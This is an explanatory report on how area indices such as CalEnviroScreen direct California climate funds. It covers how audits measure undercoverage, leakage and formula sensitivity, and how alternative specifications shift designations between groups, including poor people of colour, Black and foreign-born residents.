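# Area-based targeting of public funds by algorithm: what audits have found about harm to marginalised groups

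## How area indices direct public money

Area-based targeting means giving public money or services to people according to where they live. A government scores small areas and directs grants, priority or higher payments to those with the worst scores. The score usually comes from an area index, a formula that combines several statistics about an area into one number or rank. In the United States, the area is most often a census tract, a statistical unit that usually holds 1,200 to 8,000 people, though some indices use block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts.

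Such indices now guide different kinds of spending. California uses CalEnviroScreen (CES) to decide which neighbourhoods qualify for a reserved share of its climate funds. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, uses the Area Deprivation Index to adjust some payments to healthcare providers. Health officials used the Social Vulnerability Index and similar measures when allocating COVID-19 vaccines. Each formula is meant to favour disadvantaged places, but that does not guarantee that it reaches the disadvantaged people it should.

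### Why governments target places

Agencies use area indices partly because they are convenient. Census surveys already cover poverty, rent and schooling in every tract, and environmental agencies keep records of emissions and waste sites. CalEnviroScreen (CES) ranks communities using such data from state and federal sources, according to *About CalEnviroScreen* by the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the California agency that builds the index. Checking individual households takes forms, documents and staff, and some eligible people never apply. In *Encoding Justice with Data*, a review of environmental justice indices sponsored by US governments, Daouda and Gould (2026) link the spread of these tools to agencies that have limited enforcement capacity and want a standard measure they can apply consistently.

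Some harms also affect whole areas. Everyone near a freeway or a contaminated well is exposed, and a state cannot clean the air for just one household on a street.

Legal limits on the use of race also influence how indices are designed. US courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to government programmes that classify people by race, and since 1996 California's constitution has barred racial preferences in public employment, education and contracting. An index of pollution and poverty can direct money towards many segregated neighbourhoods without classifying anyone by race. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, points out that CES contains no indicator for race or ethnicity. New York's index, however, includes both among its population indicators.

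Targeting by area misses some people in need who live outside the chosen areas (undercoverage) and includes some people inside them who are not in need (leakage). Tract scores don't show either error because they give poor and rich streets in the same tract the same number.

### The five steps, using CalEnviroScreen

Building an area index means choosing indicators, scaling, weighting and combining them, and setting a cutoff. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) documents the version of the index that California released in July 2026, which covers about 9,100 tracts.

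**Choosing indicators.** CES 5.0 has 23 indicators in four components. Two components describe pollution and two describe the population.

| Component | Indicators | Weight of each indicator within its half of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures (pollution) | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel particles, drinking-water contaminants, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 1/12 |
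| Environmental effects (pollution) | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste | 1/18 |
| Sensitive populations (population) | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low-birth-weight infants | 1/8 |
| Socioeconomic factors (population) | Educational attainment, housing burden, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 1/10 |

Most of these indicators are proxies. There are no statewide data on the pollutants people actually take in, so OEHHA uses data on pollution sources, releases and concentrations instead. It also requires data that cover the whole state, which excludes highly local measurements even where they are more accurate.

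CES indicators have different units, such as pounds of pesticide and rates of heart attack, so the index converts each value to a percentile, which is the percentage of tracts with a lower value. Percentiles are easy to explain and need no assumption about how the raw data are distributed, but they discard magnitude. A tract at the 30th percentile is not necessarily three times as burdened as one at the 10th. August and colleagues defend this because the index is meant to find places with high values on many indicators. A method that kept magnitude could raise the scores of tracts with a few extreme values. A tract without a given hazard gets a zero for that indicator and is left out of its ranking, while a tract with missing data gets no score for the indicator.

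Indicators within a component count equally. The environmental effects component gets half the weight of the exposures component, on the reasoning that a nearby waste site shows that pollutants are present, not that people come into contact with them. Each indicator's weight, shown in the last column of the table, depends on its component's weight and on how many indicators share that component, so adding an indicator reduces the weight of the others. When OEHHA added diabetes in version 5.0, low birth weight's share of the population half fell from a sixth to an eighth, though nobody had proposed that low birth weight matters less.

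**Combining.** The formula averages the components into two halves, rescales each half so that the highest tract in the state scores 10, and multiplies:

Pollution burden = (exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2

CES score = (10 × pollution burden ÷ state maximum) × (10 × population characteristics ÷ state maximum)

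August and colleagues calculate the score of a tract in Parlier, a town southeast of Fresno, as an example. The tract ranks near the top of the state for drinking-water contaminants (99.85th percentile) and pesticides (95.15th) but low for traffic (14.65th), and its eight exposure percentiles average 64.57. Its environmental effects average 40.96, which counts at half weight and so adds 20.48. Dividing the sum, 85.05, by 1.5 gives a pollution burden of 56.70, which becomes 6.88 when scaled to 10 against the state maximum of 82.39. The two population averages, 88.54 and 81.27, have a mean of 84.91, which becomes 8.78 when scaled the same way against a maximum of 96.71. Multiplying the two scaled figures gives a score of 60.41, which puts the tract in the top 5 percent.

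To justify multiplying the two halves of the index, August and colleagues cite health research in which poverty amplifies the effect of pollution. One study of postmenopausal women found a 50 percent stronger association between fine particles and cardiovascular disease in poorer neighbourhoods. They also cite emergency planners' practice of scoring risk as threat times vulnerability. The health findings are good grounds for thinking that the two halves interact, but they do not establish how strongly, and the product of two averaged ranks does not estimate anyone's risk of illness.

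The last step is to set a cutoff, which turns a continuous score into a designation, the official status that makes an area eligible. The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), OEHHA's parent body, designates the tracts with the highest 25 percent of CES scores as disadvantaged communities. Two tracts with almost identical scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

August and colleagues acknowledge that CES is sensitive to which indicators it uses and how its formula combines them, and that critics fear this could shut vulnerable communities out of funding. Auditors had already measured how much the map changes when the formula changes.

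### Adding, multiplying and thresholds

Daouda and Gould compared how ten US indices are built. All ten use relative ranks, either percentiles or deciles, so a high score shows that an area is worse than others but not whether its air or water meets a health standard. The indices differ in how they combine the ranks. Six multiply them (CES, the Colorado, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Washington tools, and Chicago's index), and three add or average them (the federal Environmental Justice Index and the Maryland and New York indices).

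Whether an index adds or multiplies its scores matters most for places that score high on one burden and low on another. Suppose one tract scores 9 for pollution and 3 for vulnerability, and another scores 6 on each. Adding the scores gives both tracts 12, but multiplying them gives the first 27 and the second 36. An additive index treats each burden as a separate contribution, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, while a multiplicative index favours places where both are high.

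The tenth tool, the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST), produces no score. The White House Council on Environmental Quality developed it in 2022 for Justice40, a Biden administration programme with the goal of directing 40 percent of the benefits of selected federal spending to disadvantaged communities. President Trump revoked the order behind Justice40 in January 2025, but the tool remains the main American example of a threshold rule. As Daouda and Gould describe it, a tract qualifies if it meets two conditions together:

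- it is at or above a high national percentile for at least one environmental, climate or other burden;
- it is at or above the threshold for an associated socioeconomic burden, most commonly low income.

A tract completely surrounded by disadvantaged tracts also qualifies if it is at or above the 50th percentile for low income.

Under this rule, a sufficiently poor tract qualifies with a single extreme burden, while a tract that falls just short of every burden threshold fails, however many burdens it has. CES favours tracts with many burdens because averaging dilutes a single extreme one. A neighbourhood may therefore qualify under one rule and not the other. This difference reflects two views of what disadvantage is, rather than a technical mistake in either rule.

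Cutoffs vary as well. New York designates 35 percent of its tracts. Pennsylvania sets its cutoff at the 80th percentile. Chicago uses a score of 75, or 70 for a tract that borders one scoring 75 or above.

### California's reserved share

A designation affects public spending when a law ties money to it. California caps the greenhouse gas emissions of its largest polluters and requires them to hold allowances for what they emit. The state sells allowances at quarterly auctions and pays its share of the proceeds into the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund. By 2025 the auctions had raised $32.2 billion for the fund, according to a California State Assembly budget paper. The programme was known as cap-and-trade until legislators renamed it Cap-and-Invest in 2025.

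Senate Bill 535 of 2012 first reserved part of the fund for disadvantaged communities, and Assembly Bill 1550 of 2016 set the current minimums. The state's investment plan must allocate at least 25 percent of the available money to projects that are located in disadvantaged communities and benefit the people who live there, according to the statute as published in Counsel Stack's *California § 39713*. Another 5 percent must go to low-income households or communities anywhere in the state, and a further 5 percent to those outside a disadvantaged community but within half a mile of one. These two smaller shares partly remedy undercoverage because they can reach low-income people outside disadvantaged communities.

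Senate Bill 535 calls for "geographic, socioeconomic, public health, and environmental hazard criteria" but leaves CalEPA to decide how many communities should qualify. A later law, Senate Bill 862 of 2014, exempts the designations from the state's usual rulemaking procedure but requires CalEPA to hold at least one public workshop first. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) justifies the 25 percent cutoff with figures on hardship: 34.8 percent of Californians were poor or near poor in 2023, 22 percent of households experienced food insecurity, and 15.3 percent of adults over 25 lacked a high school diploma. These figures would support a cutoff of 20 or 30 percent about as well. CalEPA was also concerned that a broader designation would spread the money too thinly to do much good, and it considered continuity with earlier rounds.

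The final designation of September 2026 covers more than the top-scoring quarter of tracts. OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* lists 2,259 tracts that qualify on their overall score, 9 that have no overall score but rank in the top 5 percent for pollution (typically ports, airports or industrial zones with few residents), and 436 that overlap with tracts designated in 2022. Together these make up nearly 30 percent of all tracts. CalEPA also designates all land under the control of federally recognised tribes. As sovereign governments, tribes do not have to report much of the data that CES uses, and tribal representatives told the agency that these gaps had in effect excluded them from climate funding.

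The reserved share does not apply to all of the fund's money. In 2025 legislators gave the state fire agency $1 billion from the fund and exempted it from all the fund's requirements, according to California Climate Investments, the programme that spends the auction money. Eligibility also does not guarantee a grant. Daouda and Gould note that winning one often takes staff time and grant-writing skill, which poorer communities tend to lack.

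### Allocative harm and audits

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity from a group, or gives the group less than it should have. The term comes from machine learning research. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, credits the term's spread to two 2017 sources, one by Solon Barocas and colleagues and the other by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. In a conference talk that year, reported by Gizmodo (2017), Crawford described a system that "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource" and gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. She contrasted this with representational harm, in which a system reinforces a group's subordination, for example through stereotypes, whether or not anyone loses a resource.

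*Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of allocative harm to CalEnviroScreen (CES). Every cutoff withholds money from somebody, so withholding alone cannot count as allocative harm. Anyone claiming this harm has to show that an identifiable group gets less than it should, which requires a standard for what the group should get.

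An audit systematically examines what a decision system does and to whom, and is often done by people who did not build the system. Many auditors of large systems can study only the outputs because the data and methods are secret. CES is unusually open, with public data and a public formula, so Huynh and colleagues could recompute the scores and then vary the formula. Audits of this kind mostly concern distribution, meaning who gets what. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) draws two further concerns from the environmental justice movement that recalculating scores cannot address: whether institutions recognise the experiences of different communities, and whether residents take part in decisions.

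Like most area indices, the CES algorithm is a fixed formula with weights chosen by people rather than learned by software from past examples. Machine learning can still produce some of an index's inputs. The fine-particle indicator in CES, for instance, draws on a random forest, a machine-learning method that estimates pollution from satellite, weather and other data. For tracts whose centres lie more than 10 kilometres from a monitor, the indicator relies on those estimates alone.

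Researchers still study these formulas as algorithms because, like learned models, they use a set procedure to turn data into decisions about thousands of places at once, and even a little-noticed choice in the procedure affects all of them. Daouda and Gould group the indices with credit scores and criminal justice risk assessments. A fixed formula is harder to audit than a learned model in one respect. An auditor can check a lender's repayment predictions against what happened to the loans it approved, but CES doesn't predict an outcome, so no later event can show that a tract was wrongly left out.

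## How auditors measure a disproportionate effect

Most audits compare groups because CES predicts no outcome that an auditor could check. They look for a disproportionate effect, meaning a difference between groups in who gains or loses, measured against a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can change whether the same map looks even-handed.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is a group's share of the population. Rhodium Group, a research firm, applied it to CEJST, the federal threshold tool, and found that 34 percent of people in designated tracts were Hispanic or Latino and 22 percent were Black. People of colour made up a much larger share of these tracts than of the country, although the tool does not use race. California has published a similar check since 2013, when it removed race and ethnicity from the CES indicators. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial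 Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024), an expert committee's report, notes that in version 4.0, Latino and Black Californians lived disproportionately in the highest-scoring tracts.

When auditors compare a group's share of the money with its share of the population, they assume that people in every group have the same claim on it. If one group is twice as poor as another, giving each its population share would give the poorer group too little.

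The comparison also ignores how severe the disadvantage is, which became an issue when critics objected that CEJST left out race. The White House council replied that income and environmental burdens would capture communities of colour anyway. Journalists at Grist and E&E News supported this, finding that tracts with a larger non-white share were more likely to be designated. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, then counted how many burden thresholds each designated tract exceeded, a difference that CEJST's single label does not show. According to the National Academies, white residents made up 45 percent of the population in tracts that met at least one threshold but under 17 percent in tracts that met ten.

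Using people in need as the baseline allows for different poverty rates, but somebody has to define need. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* uses a measure of this kind for poverty predictions (2022): the share of a group that a model classes as poor, minus the share that really is poor. The equivalent for an area index is:

Gap for group g = share of g living in designated areas − share of g in need

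A negative gap means that designation reaches a smaller share of the group than need would justify.

Auditors can also compare a map with one drawn under another formula. Synapse Energy's *Justice40* compares the White House council's definition of a disadvantaged community with the Department of Energy's. The first covered 28 percent of the US population and the second 19 percent, yet people of colour made up nearly the same share of each, 64 and 65 percent. The first definition therefore covered more people of colour, about 18 percent of the US population compared with about 12 percent under the second. Auditors can use such comparisons to see who gains from a choice of formula, but not to determine which formula is right.

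None of the three baselines settles whether a difference is unlawful, which also depends on the government's justification for it.

### Undercoverage and leakage by group

Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott define the two standard targeting errors in the World Bank's *Targeting of Transfers in Developing Countries* (2004). Undercoverage is the share of poor households that a programme leaves out, and leakage is the share of recipient households that are not poor. In their example, 40 of 100 households are poor, and a programme reaches 40 households, 30 of them poor. It misses 10 of the 40 poor households, and 10 of the 40 it reaches are not poor, so both errors are 25 percent.

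For an area index, an auditor can calculate both errors separately for each group g:

Undercoverage for g = people of g in need who live outside designated areas ÷ all people of g in need

Leakage for g = people of g in designated areas who are not in need ÷ all people of g in designated areas

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 poor households. Group A's poor households mostly live close together in poor districts, and 80 percent of them are in designated tracts. Group B's poor households mostly have better-off neighbours, and only 40 percent of them are in designated tracts. Undercoverage is therefore 20 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B, although the formula does not use group membership. To see how the baselines differ, suppose also that group A has 4,000 households in total and group B has 2,000.

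| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Poor households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poor households in designated tracts | 800 | 400 |
| Better-off households in designated tracts | 400 | 200 |
| Share of the group in designated tracts | 30% | 30% |
| Undercoverage | 20% | 60% |
| Leakage | 33% | 33% |
| Gap (share designated − share poor) | +5 points | −20 points |

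This map looks even when measured by population share, because 30 percent of each group lives in designated tracts. It looks uneven when measured by need, because group B has half of the poor households but only a third of the households in designated tracts.

The gap can also mislead, because better-off households inside designated tracts offset poor households outside them. If another 400 of group B's better-off households lived in designated tracts, the group's gap would be zero, but 600 of its poor households would still live outside those tracts. Undercoverage avoids this problem because it counts only people in need.

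The World Bank book points out that both error rates treat a household just above the poverty line the same as a very rich one, and that they ignore how much each household receives. For an area index, they also measure only eligibility, not whether any money arrives. Designating more tracts lowers undercoverage but tends to raise leakage.

The results also depend on the poverty line. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, another World Bank book, advises evaluators to measure errors with the programme's own eligibility threshold rather than a more generous definition of poverty. That works for a cash benefit with an income limit, but an area index has no threshold for individual households, so the auditor has to choose one and should show how the results change under others.

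### Errors from using areas

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that people in an area share its average characteristics. The National Academies give the example of a tract with a modest median income. Most of its households may have modest incomes, or it may contain many well-off households and many very poor ones, and the median cannot distinguish the two. An auditor would commit the fallacy by concluding that poor Black residents gain funding because tracts with many Black residents do, since other residents of those tracts could be the main beneficiaries.

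The Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, lists this problem as a limitation in the documentation for a tool that checks how well geographic data represent different groups. The tool assigns each data point the characteristics of its tract. Auditors can often avoid such assumptions when they study poverty, because the Census Bureau publishes counts of poor residents by race for each tract. Health and pollution data rarely include that detail.

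Results also depend on where the boundaries run. Suppose 1,000 people live in a settlement where 60 percent are poor, next to 3,000 people of whom 10 percent are poor. A tract containing both groups has a poverty rate of 22.5 percent and may not qualify for funding. If a boundary separates them, the settlement becomes its own tract, with a poverty rate of 60 percent. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Lee, Rogers and Soifer urge political scientists to take it seriously when they use spatial data. At a National Academies workshop, participants said that CEJST had missed hardship in their communities because of averaging across tracts.

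Statistical associations tend to be stronger when data are grouped into larger geographic units, according to *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference article from UCGIS, a consortium of US universities. A correlation between race and designation across tracts may therefore overstate the link between a person's race and their chance of living in a designated area.

Huynh and colleagues replaced the tract-level socioeconomic figures in CES with finer figures for block groups, and 1.9 percent of tracts changed designation. This is a weak test of how much tract boundaries matter, because they averaged the block-group figures across each tract before calculating the scores, so a poor block group in a richer tract still couldn't qualify on its own.

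Smaller areas would reduce the ecological and boundary problems but increase survey error. Many of the socioeconomic figures in these indices come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which samples households rather than counting them all. Suppose a tract's sample contains 100 households, 30 percent of them poor. Under simple random sampling, the margin of error for the poverty rate is about 8 percentage points at 90 percent confidence. For a minority group that accounts for 20 of those households and has the same poverty rate, the margin is about 17 points.

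*Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) demonstrates the effect with 2022 survey data for Nebraska. When each racial group received surveys in proportion to its size, income estimates for Native American, Black and Asian residents had systematically larger errors than those for white residents. The estimate for the whole population met the Census Bureau's accuracy standard, but subgroup estimates often did not.

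The National Academies warn that margins of error in small areas can be so wide that it is difficult to rank tracts or say which side of a threshold they fall on. Estimates are less precise for central-city neighbourhoods and at both extremes of income, so they are weak for many of the places an area index is supposed to find. The census and the survey have also historically undercounted racial minorities, immigrants, renters, young children and people with disabilities. Random error can move a tract's score either way, but if the people the survey misses are poorer than those it reaches, the tract will look better off than it is. Merging tracts gives more precise estimates but hides differences within them. Huynh and colleagues note that CES 4.0 also lacked measures of error in its data. This makes it hard to estimate how many tracts were on the wrong side of the cutoff by chance.

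### Testing an index that has no true value

Disadvantage combines poverty, illness, pollution and more, and people disagree about what belongs in it, so even perfect data would not settle who is disadvantaged. Michaela Saisana, a statistician who helped write the OECD's manual on composite indicators, told a National Academies committee that developing one is "a delicate balance between science and art." The National Academies conclude that no single outcome, such as life expectancy, can validate the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST).

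Auditors must therefore use indirect tests. They can compare an index with outside evidence to test its validity, or with other versions of itself to test its stability.

A common way to check an index's validity is to compare its scores with health outcomes. If people in high-scoring areas die younger or fall ill more often, the score probably reflects real hardship. But an index that includes health data, as CalEnviroScreen does with asthma, cardiovascular disease and low birth weight, will correlate with health partly because of how it is built. Income may also explain much of the correlation. *Neighborhood Indices, Income, and Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Syndrome at the Census Tract Level* (2026) compares seven indices and finds that their correlations with median household income range from 0.63 to 0.88 in absolute value. A researcher would have to test whether an index predicts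 health better than income alone to show that its other components add anything.

Health records can also miss the same people an index misses. CES measures asthma by emergency visits. Huynh and colleagues argue that this may underrepresent foreign-born people, because some groups use emergency rooms less. Checking the index against hospital data could miss them again. An index can also show a strong correlation across the whole state and still serve one group badly near the cutoff.

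Auditors can also compare indices with each other. In the seven-index comparison, the Area Deprivation Index and the Environmental Justice Index put only 38.4 percent of tracts in the same quarter of the ranking, when chance alone would produce 25 percent. The closest pair, the Child Opportunity Index and the Structural Racism Effect Index, agreed on 74.1 percent. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* (2023) finds a correlation of 0.51 between the Area Deprivation Index and the Social Vulnerability Index, with 6.3 percent of tracts at least six deciles apart. High rents and home values in otherwise deprived urban areas caused some of the disagreement. These indices measure somewhat different things, so a mismatch does not show which one is wrong. Two indices can also agree because they use the same census data.

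Local knowledge can reveal gaps that statistical comparisons miss. At the National Academies workshop, Loka Ashwood of the University of Kentucky described a tract in Burke County, Georgia, that has four nuclear reactors but no CEJST designation, because the tool's pollution data did not include reactors. Field checks can also expose mistakes. One evaluation of environmental justice tools in California found hazardous waste sites up to 10 kilometres from their recorded locations. But residents need time and often money to take part, and no agency can work closely with every community on a national map.

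**Stability.** Tests of stability need no outside standard. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two linked analyses for composite indicators, with country rankings in mind. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice in the formula and recalculates the ranking under many combinations of them. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the results move. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices move them, although auditors of area indices often use that name for the whole exercise. A standard measure in this literature is:

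Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here Y is a result, such as a tract's rank, and Xᵢ is one choice, such as the scaling method. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the tract's average rank under a given scaling method while all the other choices vary. If that average differs between methods by a large amount relative to the total spread in rank, Sᵢ is close to 1 and scaling explains most of the uncertainty. A value near 0 means scaling has little effect by itself, though it may still matter in combination with other choices.

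Huynh and colleagues used changes in a tract's status under alternative specifications as a proxy for uncertainty in CalEnviroScreen, and found that about 16 percent of California tracts could change status. This figure depends partly on which alternatives the auditor tests, because each added specification can raise the number of tracts that ever change but cannot lower it. Some alternatives may also be worse than the official formula. A stable ranking can still be wrong. If every specification measures respiratory illness by emergency visits, they may all produce similar rankings that miss the same people.

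Auditors can run a stronger test for harm to a group by calculating its undercoverage under every defensible specification and reporting the range. If group B's undercoverage exceeds group A's under every specification, the finding does not depend on one debatable weight or scaling method. It still depends on the definition of need and on any data and boundaries the specifications share.

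## Rebuilding CalEnviroScreen to see which groups gain and lose

Daouda and Gould say that researchers rarely look closely at how environmental justice indices are built. Huynh and colleagues did so for CalEnviroScreen, rebuilding the index from its public documentation and then changing the formula to see which tracts moved. They posted the audit as a preprint in 2023 and published a journal version in February 2024. The journal version, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), gives the same estimate as the preprint, that designation increases a tract's funding by 104 percent. Piedmont Exedra's news report on the journal version, *California’s polluted communities could miss out on billions under state’s flawed system*, repeats the estimate that about 16 percent of tracts could change status. The detailed breakdowns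 are in the preprint and its supplement.

The auditors worked with CES 4.0, which covers 8,035 tracts and has 21 indicators. Their copy gave every tract the same designation as the state did, and the scores agreed to eight decimal places. Any difference between the official map and the auditors' later maps must therefore come from changes they made, not from mistakes in their copy. The match doesn't show that the data are accurate, because the copy reproduces any errors in the state's pollution figures.

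### Eight versions of the formula

Huynh and colleagues varied three choices, with two options for each:

- **Scaling:** percentiles, as in the official index, or z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean.
- **Combination:** multiplying the pollution and population halves, as the state does, or averaging them.
- **Health indicators:** the official three (asthma, cardiovascular disease and low birth weight), or those three plus survey-based estimates for asthma, heart disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), chronic kidney disease and cancer.

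This produces eight specifications, including the official one. For each, the table gives the share of all tracts that gain or lose designation compared with the official map.

| Scaling | Combination | Extra health indicators | Tracts that change status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | Multiply | No | Official formula |
| Percentiles | Average | No | 1.4% |
| Percentiles | Multiply | Yes | 4.3% |
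| Percentiles | Average | Yes | 4.8% |
| Z-scores | Multiply | No | 5.4% |
| Z-scores | Multiply | Yes | 7.9% |
| Z-scores | Average | No | 8.4% |
| Z-scores | Average | Yes | 9.8% |
| Any of the seven alternatives | | | 16.1% |

Switching from percentiles to z-scores moves more tracts than any other single change. Percentiles space tracts evenly, however far apart their raw values are. In the CES data, the median gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles of an indicator is 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th is 2.6. Percentile scaling treats these two gaps as nearly equal. Huynh and colleagues consider this a mistake that penalises tracts with extreme pollution.

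Whether using percentiles is a mistake depends on what the index is for. Suppose one tract is average on seven of the eight exposure indicators but eight standard deviations above the mean for pesticides, while another is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on all eight. With z-scores, the pesticide tract scores higher, averaging 1.0 against 0.9. With percentiles, it would average about 56 and the other tract about 82, if most of the indicators are roughly bell-shaped. The state prefers the percentile result because it wants CES to find places with many burdens. August and colleagues add that keeping magnitude requires confidence in the raw data and in the differences between values. This worry is reasonable for an index built largely on proxies. But the harm pollution does depends on the dose people receive, and ranks discard much of the information about dose.

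**Combination.** Multiplying puts lopsided tracts at a disadvantage. Huynh and colleagues give the example of a tract that scores 9.2 for pollution burden and 4.3 for population characteristics. The product is 39.56, which just misses the cutoff. A tract scoring 6.5 and 6.1 has a product of 39.65 and qualifies. Averaging reverses the order, with 6.75 for the lopsided tract and 6.30 for the balanced one. A little algebra explains why:

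a × b = ((a + b) ÷ 2)² − ((a − b) ÷ 2)²

Multiplying the two scores gives the square of their average, minus a penalty for the difference between them. The penalty is 6.00 for the lopsided tract and 0.04 for the balanced one.

Cases like this are uncommon. Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them, with no other change, alters the status of just 1.4 percent of tracts, so this choice, on which the US indices differ, matters less to the California map than the choice of scale. It has more effect once the data are in z-scores, where averaging raises the share of tracts that change status from 5.4 to 8.4 percent. An auditor who tested each choice separately would have missed this. Multiplying z-scores is also a problem because two below-average scores are both negative, so their product is positive. The analyst has to shift the scores above zero before multiplying, and the size of the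 shift affects the ranking.

Nearly 1,300 tracts, or 16.1 percent, change status under at least one alternative version. Each version designates about a quarter of tracts, so when one tract gains designation, another must lose it. In the version with all three changes, roughly 390 tracts gain designation and 390 lose it, about a fifth of those designated.

An ordinary update produces about as much movement. Laura August, who manages the programme at OEHHA, said that about 80 percent of designated communities kept their status in the draft of version 5.0, according to LAist's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker*. An update is supposed to move tracts because it brings in new data, but the audit kept the same data for the official indicators. Most of the movement in the audit came from choices about how to process those indicators and which health measures to add.

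Huynh and colleagues also estimated how far a tract's rank could move by fitting a statistical model to the range between each tract's highest and lowest rank across the versions. The 95 percent prediction interval spans 44 percentile ranks for a tract at the 75th percentile, where the cutoff lies, and 18 for one at the 95th. Even some tracts in the bottom 5 percent of the official ranking could qualify under another version. A typical tract near the cutoff would move less than 44 ranks, because that figure describes the outer range of movement. The 44-rank interval is still better evidence of instability than the 16.1 percent, because any ranking with a cutoff will have some tracts that cross it after a tiny change, but in a stable ranking those tracts would move only a few places.

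### Equal weights and unequal influence

The climate fund pays for housing, public transport, farm subsidies and wildfire protection, among other things. Huynh and colleagues doubted that one index could suit all these uses, since pollution may be a poor guide to where affordable housing should go. They tested this by leaving out each of the four components in turn. Removing the exposures component changed the status of 16.9 percent of tracts, while removing any one of the others changed 7.4 to 8.1 percent.

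These changes are much larger than a switch to z-scores, and the state could not adopt all of them. For example, an index with no socioeconomic component would not satisfy Senate Bill 535. The results still show how much could change if each spending programme had its own index.

The audit also measured how well each indicator alone predicts designation, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen designated tract has a higher value on the indicator than a randomly chosen undesignated one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Educational attainment scored 0.91, while pesticide use scored 0.52 and impaired waters 0.53.

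How strongly an indicator correlates with the others explains 96 percent of the variation in how well it predicts designation. Poverty, unemployment and low education tend to occur in the same places, so they reinforce one another in the score. Heavy pesticide use occurs in places that may not have the other burdens, so a farming town near the top of the state for pesticides can still depend on its other scores to qualify. The official weights do not account for the variation in predictive power. Pesticide use, as one of eight exposure indicators, had a larger weight in its half of the formula than impaired waters did, yet both predict designation almost equally badly.

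Equal weighting gives the most influence to whatever the data measure several times. An agency that wanted pesticides and education to have equal influence would have to give them unequal weights.

Advocates have sometimes cited the audit for a point it hardly tested. Brightline (2026), a Bay Area group, cites it in a letter about CES to support the argument that tract averages hide severe local burdens in dense, expensive cities. Huynh and colleagues added block-group figures to their main analysis, which raised the total only from 16.1 to 16.5 percent, but they averaged those figures back up to tracts, so the test could neither confirm nor refute Brightline's argument.

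### Which groups move

Huynh and colleagues looked more closely at the alternative with z-scores, averaging and extra health indicators. They had specified it in advance, which guards against choosing a version because of the groups it favours. On average, this alternative gave more designations to tracts with many poor people of colour, but fewer to people of colour overall.

Replacing one designated tract with another can bring in more poor people of colour while covering fewer people of colour overall. In an invented example, two tracts have 4,000 residents each. The tract that loses designation has 3,600 residents of colour, 720 of whom are poor. The tract that replaces it has 2,400 residents of colour, 960 of whom are poor. The swap adds 240 poor people of colour but covers 1,200 fewer people of colour in total.

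The official formula is fairer to people of colour when measured by population share, but the alternative places more poor people of colour in designated tracts. The audit doesn't establish which is the right measure of fairness. Because the alternative makes three changes at once, the comparison also can't show which of them causes the trade-off.

CES 4.0 did not include cancer or chronic kidney disease, though both are linked to pollution. Huynh and colleagues found that if such health indicators were added, tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation.

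Low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants, and in CES 4.0 it made up a third of the health component. Each indicator added to the component reduces that share. Cancer also disproportionately affects Black people, but to a lesser extent, so including it does not make up for the reduced share of low birth weight.

Suppose a tract is at the 80th percentile for asthma, the 70th for cardiovascular disease and the 96th for low birth weight. Its health component averages 82. If the state adds cancer and kidney disease and the tract is at the 72nd percentile for both, the average falls to 78, even though the tract is worse than most of the state on both new diseases.

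Neither version is clearly right. The index with three indicators may miss serious illness in other communities, while the one with five gives less weight to a condition that reflects a long-standing racial disparity in health. When OEHHA added diabetes in version 5.0, it diluted low birth weight in the same way. Whether this also hurt Black neighbourhoods depends on where diabetes is most common, which Huynh and colleagues did not test.

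**Foreign-born residents.** Counting emergency visits for asthma can miss people who rarely use emergency rooms. Huynh and colleagues add that it can miss immigrants from countries where asthma is rarer, who may have other respiratory diseases. When they replaced these counts with survey-based estimates of COPD, tracts where at least 30 percent of residents were foreign-born gained designations. Below that level, results were similar with either measure.

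This finding, unlike the one about birth weight, concerns a measurement problem. If two neighbourhoods have equally bad respiratory health but people in one visit the emergency room less, an index based on emergency visits will wrongly rate that one as healthier. Still, Huynh and colleagues say only that CES *potentially* underrepresents foreign-born people. COPD and asthma are different diseases, so some of the gain could reflect where COPD is common rather than where asthma goes unrecorded. The substitute, a survey that asks about diagnosed illness, will also miss people who never got a diagnosis, and LAist notes that some immigrants are less likely to see a doctor at all.

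### Tuning the formula to favour a party

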